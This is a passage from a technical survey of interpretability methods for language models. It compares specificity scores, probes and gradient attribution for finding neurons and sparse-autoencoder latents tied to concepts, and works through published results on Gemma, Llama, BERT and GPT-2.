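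Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, score the latents of models that describe images. To make a model forget a concept such as fish, they compare images with and without it. They divide each latent's average activation by the total for all latents, separately for the two sets, and subtract:

score = (latent's share of activation with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

The division works like BM25's length correction. If images with fish activate all latents more strongly, that alone doesn't raise a latent's score. If the totals are equal and every firing has the same strength, the score is proportional to p − q and ranks the five components in the same order as the probeless score. It keeps the sign of the difference, so D and any latent that fires less when the concept is present come last.

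Both scores favour components with large activations. If B's activations were twice as strong, B would score far higher than A without being any more specific. Neurons can also differ in how much they vary. A neuron whose average moves from 10 to 11 scores higher than one whose average moves from 0 to 0.9, even if the first typically varies by 5 and the second by 0.1.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes this problem. The result is Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, which here would be 0.2 for the first neuron and 9 for the second. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, use it for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Their SAEs keep the 64 strongest latents at each token. They take each latent's maximum over the 50 tokens that represent the robot's actions, compute Cohen's d between tasks with and without a concept,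 and multiply it by the share of samples in which the latent is among the top 64. They added the frequency factor because a latent with a high average activation can still be missing from the top 64 in many samples, which limits its causal effect.

The factor does lower the scores of rare latents, but it isn't quite a term frequency, which would count only samples with the concept. It counts all samples, so latents that are common everywhere get higher scores, the opposite of IDF. If we treat each firing as a 1, Cohen's d is 3.30 for E, 2.78 for A and 2.37 for B. Multiplying by the share of all 10,000 texts on which each fires gives 0.50 for B, 0.21 for E and 0.06 for A. B's lead is this large because only 2 per cent of the texts are about chemistry. If we count only chemistry texts, B still scores slightly higher than A, at 2.25 against 2.22.

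### Letting one component rank the texts

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) score each neuron by how well it ranks sentences that contain a concept above those that don't, rather than by comparing averages. For each neuron, they sort the sentences by the neuron's maximum activation over the tokens, highest first, and calculate average precision, a standard measure in search. At each sentence that contains the concept, precision is the share of sentences up to that point that contain it. Average precision is the mean of these values, so a neuron that ranks every sentence with the concept above every sentence without it scores 1. They call the neurons with the highest scores expert units.

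Average precision needs no firing threshold, and multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change it. It also directly measures how well the evidence puts relevant texts first, which is what the probability ranking principle is about. But it assumes that stronger activations are better evidence, so a neuron whose middle range signals the concept would score badly.

Unlike the RSJ weight, average precision depends on how common the concept is among the inputs. If we treat all the texts a component fires on as tied, its average precision is p times the share of its firings that are on chemistry, plus (1 − p) times the share of all texts that are about chemistry. The next table compares the full contrast set with a random sample of 200 texts, assuming the same firing rates in both.

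| Component | 9,800 other texts | 200 other texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.26 | 0.91 |

With the full contrast set, the order is the same as for the offer weight, and A is far ahead. With sets of equal size, E overtakes A, and B scores fairly well. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the sizes of the two sets. *ExpertLens* (2025) tries thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 for calling a neuron an expert. At 0.5, C would pass with equal sets because of three firings, but only A would pass with the full contrast set.

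The contents of the contrast set matter as much as its size. Suau and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 sentences with each concept and up to 1,000 without it. For 1,344 concepts, the contrast sentences lacked the keyword. For 297 others, they contained the keyword in another sense, such as "note" as a reminder instead of a musical note. In the model RoBERTa-large, nearly every concept in the first group had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90. In the second group, the best scores varied widely, and many concepts had no good neuron. Some of the high scores in the first group presumably came from neurons that recognised the word and not its meaning.

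Lucky matches are a problem again when the set of examples is small. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used average precision to find neurons for five personality traits, with only 60 questionnaire statements in total. It selected the top 1,000 neurons per trait to see which layers contained them. With so few statements and so many neurons, some of those 1,000 probably ranked the statements well by chance, and average precision doesn't correct for this.

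### The scores side by side

The last column ranks the five components from best to worst, using firings alone. The ranking uses three topics for LAPE and 33 for the overlap method.

| Score | Labels needed | Activation strength | Rare components | Dependence on the contrast set | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSJ weight | concept or not | ignored | can rank high by luck | contents matter, size affects only precision of the estimate | A, C, E, B, D |
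| Offer weight | concept or not | ignored | rank low | as for the RSJ weight | A, E, B, C, D |
| LAPE with threshold | many concepts | ignored | removed by the threshold | depends on the list of concepts | A, E, B |
| SAE-LAPE | many concepts | ignored | removed by strict thresholds | depends on the list of concepts | none pass |
| Distribution overlap | many concepts | full range, including negative values | rejected, as overlap is near 1 | depends on the most similar concept outside the group | E, A, B, C, D |
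| Unlearning rule | forget and retain texts | ignored | rank low | decides only which latents pass the limit | A, C, D |
| Probeless difference | two or more labels | average, without rescaling | rank low unless very strong | contents matter, size hardly does | E, A, B, C, D |
| Difference of activation shares | concept or not | average, relative to all latents | rank low unless very strong | contents matter, size hardly does | E, A, B, C, D |
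| Effect size × frequency | concept or not | average, relative to its spread | rank low | the concept's share of samples affects the frequency factor | B, E, A, C, D |
| Average precision | concept or not | order only | rank low | contents and size both matter | A, E, B, C, D |

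## Testing the score with probes

A sum of RSJ weights can serve as a simple probe because it is a naive Bayes classifier. Lecture slides from LMU Munich describe naive Bayes as a sum of evidence, in which each weight measures how well a term indicates the class and the prior measures how common the class is.

Including the prior odds turns the sum into a prediction:

log odds of chemistry = constant + the RSJ weights of all components that fire

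The constant contains the prior odds and every component's term for not firing. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, has the same form, a constant plus one weight per component. With a single component, the values also match. Without the 0.5 correction, A's counts give a constant of −5.50 and a weight of 6.88, and a logistic regression trained on A's firings alone gives the same values.

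The methods differ once there are several components. Naive Bayes assumes that the components fire independently within each set of texts. Logistic regression drops that assumption and fits all the weights together.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the network contains an exact copy of A, which fires on the same 200 texts. As before, A's firing multiplies the prior odds of 200 to 9,800 by 196, which gives a probability of 0.80. Naive Bayes treats the copy's firing as new evidence and multiplies by 196 again, which raises the odds to 784 to 1 and the probability to 0.9987. But the copy always fires when A does, so its firing adds no information. The correct probability is still 0.80, because 160 of the 200 texts on which both fire are about chemistry. A probability of 0.9987 implies about one error in 785 such texts, but the classifier makes 40 errors in 200.

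Logistic regression avoids this error because the two weights only have to add up to 6.88. The split depends on the penalty that researchers usually put on large weights. A ridge penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so an equal split (3.44 each) gives half the penalty of putting all the weight on one component. A lasso penalty adds up absolute values, so every split gives the same penalty. If the copy were slightly worse than A, lasso would tend to give A nearly all the weight and the copy none. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) describe the same contrast in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, where ridge brings out groups of correlated neurons and lasso brings out a few strongly predictive ones.

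A good detector can therefore have a probe weight near zero if it adds little to the other components. The RSJ weight is calculated for each component separately, so A and its copy both get 6.88, which is what we want when listing every component that responds to chemistry.

Naive Bayes can tolerate some dependence, as long as it is equally strong in both sets of texts. Cooper (1991), in *Some Inconsistencies and Misnomers in Probabilistic Information Retrieval*, called this "linked dependence":

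P(A and B fire | chemistry) / P(A and B fire | other) = P(A fires | chemistry) / P(A fires | other) × P(B fires | chemistry) / P(B fires | other)

Cooper considered this much more plausible than independence, and suspected that search engines would gain little from data on which words occur together.

For components that detect a concept well, I think even linked dependence is a lot to ask.

A and its copy fire together on 80 per cent of chemistry texts, which is 1.25 times the 64 per cent that independence predicts. On other texts they fire together 245 times as often as independence predicts. Dividing 245 by 1.25 gives 196, the factor by which naive Bayes overstates the odds. Components that fire on most chemistry texts would often fire together there by chance, so their actual rate of firing together can't be much higher than the chance rate. On other texts it can be much higher, because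 each component rarely fires. Linked dependence therefore fails if two good detectors tend to make the same mistakes, such as firing on recipes that contain vinegar.

A violated assumption doesn't always spoil the ranking. Fuhr (1992), in *Probabilistic Models in Information Retrieval*, works through 20 documents, 12 of them relevant, and a query with two terms:

| Terms in the document | Probability from the model | Actual share relevant |
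|---|---|---|
| both | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| only the first | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| only the second | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The texts are still ranked correctly, even though every probability is wrong. Adding a copy of A would also preserve the order if A and the copy were the only components, because they fire on the same texts. With more components, the copy can change the order. For example, a text on which only B and E fire scores 4.32 + 5.21 = 9.53, and a text on which only A fires scores 6.86. Adding the copy raises the second text's score to 13.72, which moves it above the first. Rankings are therefore most likely to be wrong when some kinds of evidence have many near-duplicates among the components and others have few.

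### Running the test

A fair test needs texts that weren't used to compute the score. A researcher can use one group of texts to compute scores and train probes, another to choose settings such as the firing threshold, and a third for the final result. Texts from the same source should stay in the same group. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues warn in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that picking the best of many probes by their results on the final group can make a method look better than it is.

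The simplest probe uses one component. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes, along with larger ones, for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models. They measured precision (the share of positive answers that are correct), recall (the share of positive cases the probe finds) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half. If each of the five components answers "chemistry" whenever it fires, the results are:

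| Component | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

F1 ranks the components in the same order as the offer weight. For a component that either fires or doesn't, AUC equals (1 + p − q)/2, so it ranks components by p − q and puts E first. Which specificity score passes the test therefore depends partly on the measure used. AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so B scores well despite its low precision.

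Probes can also fail on rare concepts. A logistic regression trained on B alone gives a 9 per cent probability of chemistry when B fires, so at the usual 50 per cent cut-off it never predicts chemistry. Gurnee and colleagues suggest moving the cut-off or giving the rarer class more weight in training. They also explain that high precision with low recall can mean that a neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French, while low precision with high recall can mean that it responds to something broader or is polysemantic. Precision and recall alone are not enough to tell whether the neuron responds to something broader or is polysemantic.

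Larger probes use at most k components. Trying every possible set would take too long, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons with the largest differences between class averages. They then retrained the probe repeatedly, keeping only the neurons with the largest weights each time. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. The k best individual components needn't make the best set. For example, adding a copy of A to A doesn't improve the probe, but adding E could help it find chemistry texts that A misses.

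Comparing probes that use different numbers of neurons (k) shows how concentrated a concept is. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, small probes did poorly. Accuracy rose until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. A specificity score would have found no good "falsehood neuron", even though a probe could separate true statements from false ones. The researchers suspect that the large probe detected the model's response to unexpected words rather than falsehood itself.

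Two controls help to show how much of a result comes from the chosen components. One is to train the same probe on randomly chosen components. For parts of speech in the language model BERT, Fan and colleagues got these accuracies from a linear probe:

| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| difference between averages | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| weights of a ridge probe | 0.95 | 0.98 |
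| chance | 0.81 | 0.92 |

An accuracy of 0.96 sounds impressive, but 100 random neurons come within four points of it.

The other control replaces the real labels with random ones. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and subtracted the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real ones. Because the same words recur in the test data, a probe that memorises words also does well on the random labels, so the difference is small. For whole texts, a researcher could give all texts from one source the same random label.

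Neither control can make up for a poor contrast set. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron for politicians. If all the negative examples are names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will pass as one. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron for people will pass.

### How the rankings compare

Antverg and Belinkov compared neuron rankings from their probeless score, the difference between average activations, with rankings from two kinds of probe. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. Earlier studies had judged each ranking with the probe that produced it, so Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both probes. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own best ranking. A good result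 could therefore come from a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons. With the same probe, the probeless ranking generally did better than a random one but usually worse than the two probe-based rankings.

Fan and colleagues tried to avoid relying on any one probe by scoring methods on their agreement. They applied six methods to BERT and two related models, and checked how many of the top 10 to 50 neurons (out of 768 per layer) each pair of methods shared. On BERT, the overlaps were:

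| Methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| probeless and elastic net (a probe with both penalties) | up to 66% |
| lasso and elastic net | up to 64% |
| probeless and lasso | up to 55% |
| probeless and IoU | at most 30% |
| ridge and any other method | at most 29% |
| random choice and any method | under 3% |

A simple difference between averages thus agreed with some probes much better than the ridge probe did, so a score has no single "probe ranking" to match. Intersection over union (IoU) is the method closest to the table of counts. It divides the number of cases where the neuron fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. This gives 160/240 = 0.67 for A, and always ranks components in the same order as F1. IoU's low overlap with the probeless score shows that replacing activations with firings can change the ranking a lot.

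Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods can outvote a better one that finds different neurons. Three of their six methods were linear probes that differed only in their penalties. Later studies turned to SAE latents and put more emphasis on strong baselines.

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. In each task they ranked the latents of an SAE for the model Gemma-2-9B by the probeless score, then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the model's own activations, picked the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. The regression on latents was picked in 14 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average result. It outperformed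 the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets, and it brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens, instead of its value at the last one, raised the share of wins to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use all tokens. These results are more informative about latents than about the score, because the baselines had access to the model's full activations. They suggest that a short list of top latents leaves out information that an ordinary probe can use.

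Single latents could still be excellent detectors on familiar data. One reached an AUC of 0.99 at recognising sentences with the phrase "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it responded to the English phrase but not the French one. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. A logistic regression on the model's activations also responded most strongly to punctuation. A score and a probe can therefore agree on held-out texts because both rely on the same shortcut, so testing on texts from a different source is a better check.

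A latent can also be less affected by bad labels than a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences from a grammar dataset, and the majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels more often than a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels did.

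Even a latent that passes a test on new data may owe little to the SAE's training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stayed random, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the half that rebuilds the activations. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a benchmark of probes with few latents, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The SAEs for one of the models had 73,728 latents, so some random ones will presumably match almost any concept fairly well. Detecting a concept is therefore not enough to make a latent one of the units into which the model itself divides its information.

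Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, trained no probes but measured a closely related quantity. For each component, they compared the distributions of its activations across concepts using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for fully separate ones. Its square is proportional to the information that one activation gives about which concept is present, if all concepts are equally common. It therefore limits what any probe could learn from that component alone. The averages over all components in a layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

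| Dataset | Model's own activations | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| encyclopedia topics (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| news topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

The gains are large, but one rule may inflate them. A component gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. With chemistry and "other" as the two concepts, C and D would each score 1 from three firings, ahead of A at 0.77. Without the rule, C would score 0.09. The rule should rarely affect the model's own activations, which have a value on every input, but it could favour SAEs with many rare latents.

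### Readable information and used information

When a specificity score and a probe agree on new texts, this is evidence that a component detects the concept, but not that later layers use it. Antverg and Belinkov found that tests of detection and use can give different results. The probeless ranking usually did worse than the probe rankings in probing tests, but changing its top neurons usually altered the model's output in the intended way more often than changing the top neurons from the probe rankings.

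Fereidouni and colleagues report a link between separability and control. Where the average distance was higher, partly suppressing a concept's components damaged that concept more relative to others, with a correlation of 0.77. But each data point describes a whole layer or SAE on one dataset, so the correlation doesn't show which components within a layer matter.

Gurnee and colleagues tested individual neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation. Ablating them one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by these facts. They suggest that the neurons may respond to a fact the model has already worked out, or that other neurons provide the same information. The second explanation would apply to A and its exact copy. Ablating A alone might change nothing, even if later layers depend on the signal that both carry.

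## Testing the score with gradients

Ablation would show whether removing A changes the output when its copy remains. But it takes a separate run of the model for every component on every text, and attribution is a substitute that uses less compute.

### From a gradient to a prediction

Attribution estimates how changing an activation would affect a chosen output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, by multiplying the change by the output's gradient with respect to that activation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every activation. For example, if a latent has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1, ablating it changes its activation by −4, so the log-probability should fall by about 0.4. If an edit changes the latent at several tokens, the estimate is the sum of the products for those tokens.

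This prediction assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which is accurate for small edits but can fail for large ones. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a neuron's activation. At w = 6, the probability is 0.998 and the gradient is 0.0025, so the predicted effect of ablating the neuron is a fall of 0.015. Ablation sets w to 0, where the probability is actually 0.5.

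Integrated gradients deal with this by following the whole curve. The researcher raises the activation from zero to its actual value in m equal steps and computes the gradient at each step:

attribution = w × (average gradient at w/m, 2w/m, …, w)

Chen and colleagues use 16 steps. In the example, this gives an attribution of 0.45, close to the true fall of 0.498. As the number of steps increases, the attribution approaches the exact effect of ablation, provided that only this neuron changes as it is scaled. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes much less computation, but then only the sum of their attributions matches a real effect, that of ablating the whole layer.

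For gated neurons, Chen and colleagues scale the linear value and leave the gate unchanged, so the activation also rises from zero to its actual value. Scaling the gate instead identified neurons that were less useful.

### Why observation can't settle the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that a statistic of activations and outputs, however good, cannot replace gradients in general. In one of their examples, a model has two activations that are equal on every input, and its output is the second activation. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but adding 1 to the first activation does not change the output.

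Other models would look exactly the same from outside:

| Output computed by the model | Output on natural inputs | Effect of adding 1 to the first activation |
|---|---|---|
| second | X | 0 |
| first | X | 1 |
| 10 × first − 9 × second | X | 10 |
| 2 × second − first | X | −1 |

Any statistic computed from natural activations and outputs has the same value for all four models, so we can't use it to determine which effect is the true one, even with more data of the same kind.

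The general proof works the same way. Natural inputs vary the activations in some directions but not others. In the example, the two activations are always equal, so we can add any multiple of their difference to the model's formula without changing any observation. Guo and colleagues show that such an addition is possible whenever the average edit is not a combination of differences between observed activations. The observations are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that we can't rule out such additions in advance, so a strong theory of what the later layers compute could narrow the range of possible effects.

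In their experiments, this condition held almost everywhere. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can differ in at most ten directions. The activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each token. In every model, more than 99.9 per cent of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions, partly because the groups were so small. With enough varied prompts, activations might vary in every direction, and the proof would no longer apply.

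Specificity scores such as IDF, the RSJ weight and BM25's saturating factor depend only on activations and, in some cases, on the texts' labels. If we keep the network up to the layer we are scoring and replace everything after it, every score stays the same, but the effect of changing a component could become anything. Guo and colleagues' result therefore covers scores of this kind, although they tested none of them.

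A gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the network's weights, not from a record of its behaviour. The proof also doesn't settle the empirical question of whether specific components tend to have strong effects in trained networks.

### Three ways for a prediction to go wrong

A specificity score only ranks components, but a linear probe trained to predict the output also implies an amount. If the log-probability is 0.5 higher whenever a latent's activation is 1 higher, then removing an activation of 4 should lower it by 2. Guo and colleagues split the gap between this kind of prediction and the attribution into three terms. They give a small example of each:

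| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| two equal copies | the second copy | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

When the response is curved, the probe and the gradient can give different slopes, because the probe fits a straight line through the observed points while the gradient measures the slope at each point. In the first example, the line from −1 to 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both ends. Guo and colleagues call this difference the Stein residual.

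The activations of components that respond to the same concept are correlated, so a probe that reads one component also attributes the others' effects to it, but an edit changes only that component. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias. It also arises between tokens, because many probes read only the last token, while ablation removes a latent wherever it fires. If a latent never fires on the last token, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect.

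Ablation changes an activation most where the latent is most active, and the output may also be most sensitive there. In the third example, the gradient is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2. The corresponding edits are 0 and −2, so the average of the products is −1, but the average edit times the average gradient is only −0.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the two calculations give the same result.

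The third term can be especially large for latents that rarely fire, which IDF weights most heavily. Guo and colleagues split the attribution of each ablation into a part from average activation and a part from this joint variation. The joint-variation part was larger in 17 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The third example also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0 in one case and by 1 in the other, an average of 0.5, as the probe predicted. The one-pass attribution is twice the actual drop because the curve flattens as x falls. A correct gradient can therefore poorly predict the effect of a large edit, so attribution needs testing against real interventions.

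### The test on four models

Guo and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving the last letter of a word, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them. As the output, they measured the log-probability of the right answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task.

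They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. A probe trained on all the prompts of a task would mostly have picked up differences in answer and length.

They selected latents in the usual observational way, using FDFI, a statistical method that measures how much each latent helps predict the output while allowing for correlations between latents. For each selected latent and task, they compared the probe's coefficient (the predicted effect of adding one unit at the last token) with the attribution of the same edit. They also ablated each latent individually and checked both predictions against the result.

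| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Right sign for ablation: gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign for ablation: probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error for ablation: gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error for ablation: probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

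The probe coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times too large. To check whether noise alone could explain this, Guo and colleagues simulated noisy coefficients whose true values equalled the attributions. None of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a median ratio as small as the real one.

The probe looks worse than a coin toss at predicting signs, but this comparison is harsh because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever a latent is inactive on the last token. A fairer comparison uses probes that average over all tokens, as many scores for whole texts do. These probes almost never missed an edit completely, but their predictions were still too large. Attributions were typically between 6 and 30 per cent of the predicted values, and the signs disagreed in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

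Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly. Guo and colleagues took the ten latents per task with the largest probe coefficients and moved each by a quarter of its standard deviation. The attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001. This mainly confirms that the gradients are correct, because steps this small typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1 per cent.

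Larger steps are a more demanding test. When the added amount equalled a latent's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign in at least 93 per cent of cases in every model. At five times that amount, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the latents that FDFI had selected, so it is not a reliable substitute for measuring the effect of steering that hard.

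### Choosing latents by attribution

Better predictions matter most if they lead a researcher to choose different latents. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first for the task raised this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter of the size. Attribution predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

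A broader comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task and counted how often each ranking of FDFI's selected latents put the one with the strongest steering response first. With a steering step of one standard deviation, attribution succeeded in all 28, FDFI in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. Random choice would succeed in about 3. Attribution succeeded in 16 when the step equalled each latent's highest activation, and in 5 when the step was five times that size.

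These rankings used the same prompts as the steering, so Guo and colleagues also ran a test on new prompts. Each method chose a set of up to ten latents per task, and the researchers ablated all the latents in a set at once. The table compares the size of each set's effect on the answer's log-probability with that of the set chosen by attribution.

| Rival method | Cases where attribution had the larger effect | Average advantage |
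|---|---|---|
| correlation | 28 of 28 | 0.95 |
| rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 |
| probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 |
| difference between averages | 24 of 28 | 0.72 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 |

The exception is FDFI, which attribution beat on average, but by a margin that could be due to the choice of tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had the larger effect. An observational method can therefore come close to attribution in practice, though none can guarantee it. Most of attribution's average advantage over each of the other methods comes from Gemma-2-9B.

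The difference between averages is the method most similar to the specificity scores, since Antverg and Belinkov's probeless ranking uses it when there are two labels. Here, the two groups were prompts on which the model gave the right answer a high probability and prompts on which it gave a low one, rather than texts with and without a concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the sets chosen by this difference did as well as those chosen by attribution.

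The experiments cover one layer per model, short prompts with known answers, and only 23 latent-task pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. A strong attribution also doesn't show that a latent is necessary for a behaviour or its only cause.

Every test measured how much an edit changed the right answer, and none measured whether other answers stayed the same. This is the larger gap for someone looking for the parts of a network that carry a concept such as chemistry, because a latent that every task needs would score very well. Attribution needs something like a contrast set before it can find components with a specific effect.

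### Inverse frequency applied to attributions

Chen and colleagues supply one by counting how often a neuron matters, instead of how often it fires. Their method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA), turns each question into multiple choice, so that the model's whole answer is one letter. It then works as follows:

1. Ask the question with three prompt templates, shuffling the options, and add up each neuron's integrated gradients for the right letter.
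2. Divide by the total over all neurons, so that scores are comparable between questions.
3. Put every neuron that scores at least a fifth of the highest score into the question's "cluster".
4. Multiply each neuron's attribution by its inverse cluster attribution, log(all clusters / (clusters containing the neuron + 1)).
5. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest products, then remove "common neurons", those found in more than 30 per cent of all clusters.

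The product has the form of TF-IDF. Questions take the place of documents, and a neuron "occurs" in a question if its attribution there is high enough. A neuron that fires on every question can still have a high IDF if it affects few answers.

Each document here is a single question rather than a whole subject, which matters as much as it did for firings. Suppose the clusters come from all 552 questions on the six school subjects. A neuron that helps with one chemistry question gets a weight of log(552/2) = 5.62, while a neuron that helps with all 100 chemistry questions and no others gets log(552/101) = 1.70. The weight is therefore higher for neurons tied to single facts than for a chemistry neuron, which suits editing one fact but not finding the neurons for a subject. Counting subjects instead of questions would avoid this.

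Chen and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting them to zero or doubling them. They divided the average change in the probability of the right answer on related questions by the change on questions from unrelated fields, and called the result the probability change ratio. The next table gives the results of setting neurons to zero in Llama-2-7B.

| Neurons chosen by | Subjects: related | Subjects: unrelated | Ratio | Languages: related | Languages: unrelated | Ratio |
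|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attribution alone | −82.8% | −74.1% | 1.1 | −81.6% | −36.9% | 2.2 |
| attribution × inverse frequency | −59.3% | −33.6% | 1.8 | −71.5% | −8.4% | 8.5 |
| the same, without common neurons | −27.7% | −5.0% | 5.6 | −56.2% | +1.6% | 36.0 |

Doubling the number of neurons gave the same order, with ratios of 2.5, 2.8 and 4.4 for subjects and 6.5, 10.4 and 41.2 for languages. Choosing the neurons with the highest activations gave a ratio of about 1 in every case. Setting those neurons to zero roughly halved the probability of the right answer on both related and unrelated subject questions.

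Each row appears to add one step to the previous row. Chen and colleagues describe the first variant as using only attribution, so it presumably keeps the common neurons too, and its heavy damage to unrelated questions fits this reading. If so, no row shows the effect of removing common neurons without using the inverse-frequency weight, and that removal might account for most of the gain by itself.

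### Why removal helps more than a weight

For subjects, inverse frequency raised the ratio from 1.1 to 1.8, and removing common neurons raised it to 5.6. The weight has so little effect partly because it is logarithmic. A neuron in half of the 552 clusters keeps a weight of 0.69, compared with 2.88 for a neuron in 30 clusters. The more common neuron still ranks higher if its attribution is more than about 4.2 times as large. The weight reaches zero only for a neuron in practically every cluster.

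Many common neurons will appear in only some of the clusters. Those that Chen and colleagues list mostly promote one kind of token, such as the letter B, the letter C, punctuation marks or the names of months. A neuron for the letter B should help mainly when B is the right answer, so it will be missing from many clusters even though it has nothing to do with any subject.

The weight also has a limited effect because moving a neuron down the ranking changes nothing unless it falls out of the top 20. Removing the common neurons left an average of 12.9 neurons per question for subjects and 15.2 for languages, so as many as a third of the neurons that remained after weighting for subjects were still common ones.

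Spärck Jones's test counted the relevant documents a search could no longer reach. The probability change ratio has no such penalty, which is why this result seems to contradict hers for common words. In the table, removing neurons cut the effect on related subject questions from 83 to 28 per cent, a loss of two thirds, but the ratio rose because the effect on unrelated questions fell by a larger proportion.

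The ratio therefore rewards specificity by design, so a method that removes neurons with widespread effects should do well on it. This suits someone who wants to change chemistry answers without harming geography answers, and cutting the damage to unrelated questions from 74 to 5 per cent is a substantial gain. But the ratio can be high when both effects are tiny, and it is unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The 36.0 for languages is 56.20 divided by 1.56. If the unrelated questions had changed by 3 per cent, which would hardly matter in practice, the ratio would have been about 19. Reporting both effects separately is more informative.

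Chen and colleagues also counted how often changing the neurons flipped the model's answer. For subjects, setting the neurons chosen by the full method to zero flipped 18.2 per cent of answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for those chosen by an older attribution method that uses no inverse frequency. This suggests that the full method's neurons do more than score well on a ratio. The result is puzzling, though, because the older method's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 86 per cent, about three times as much as the full method's did.

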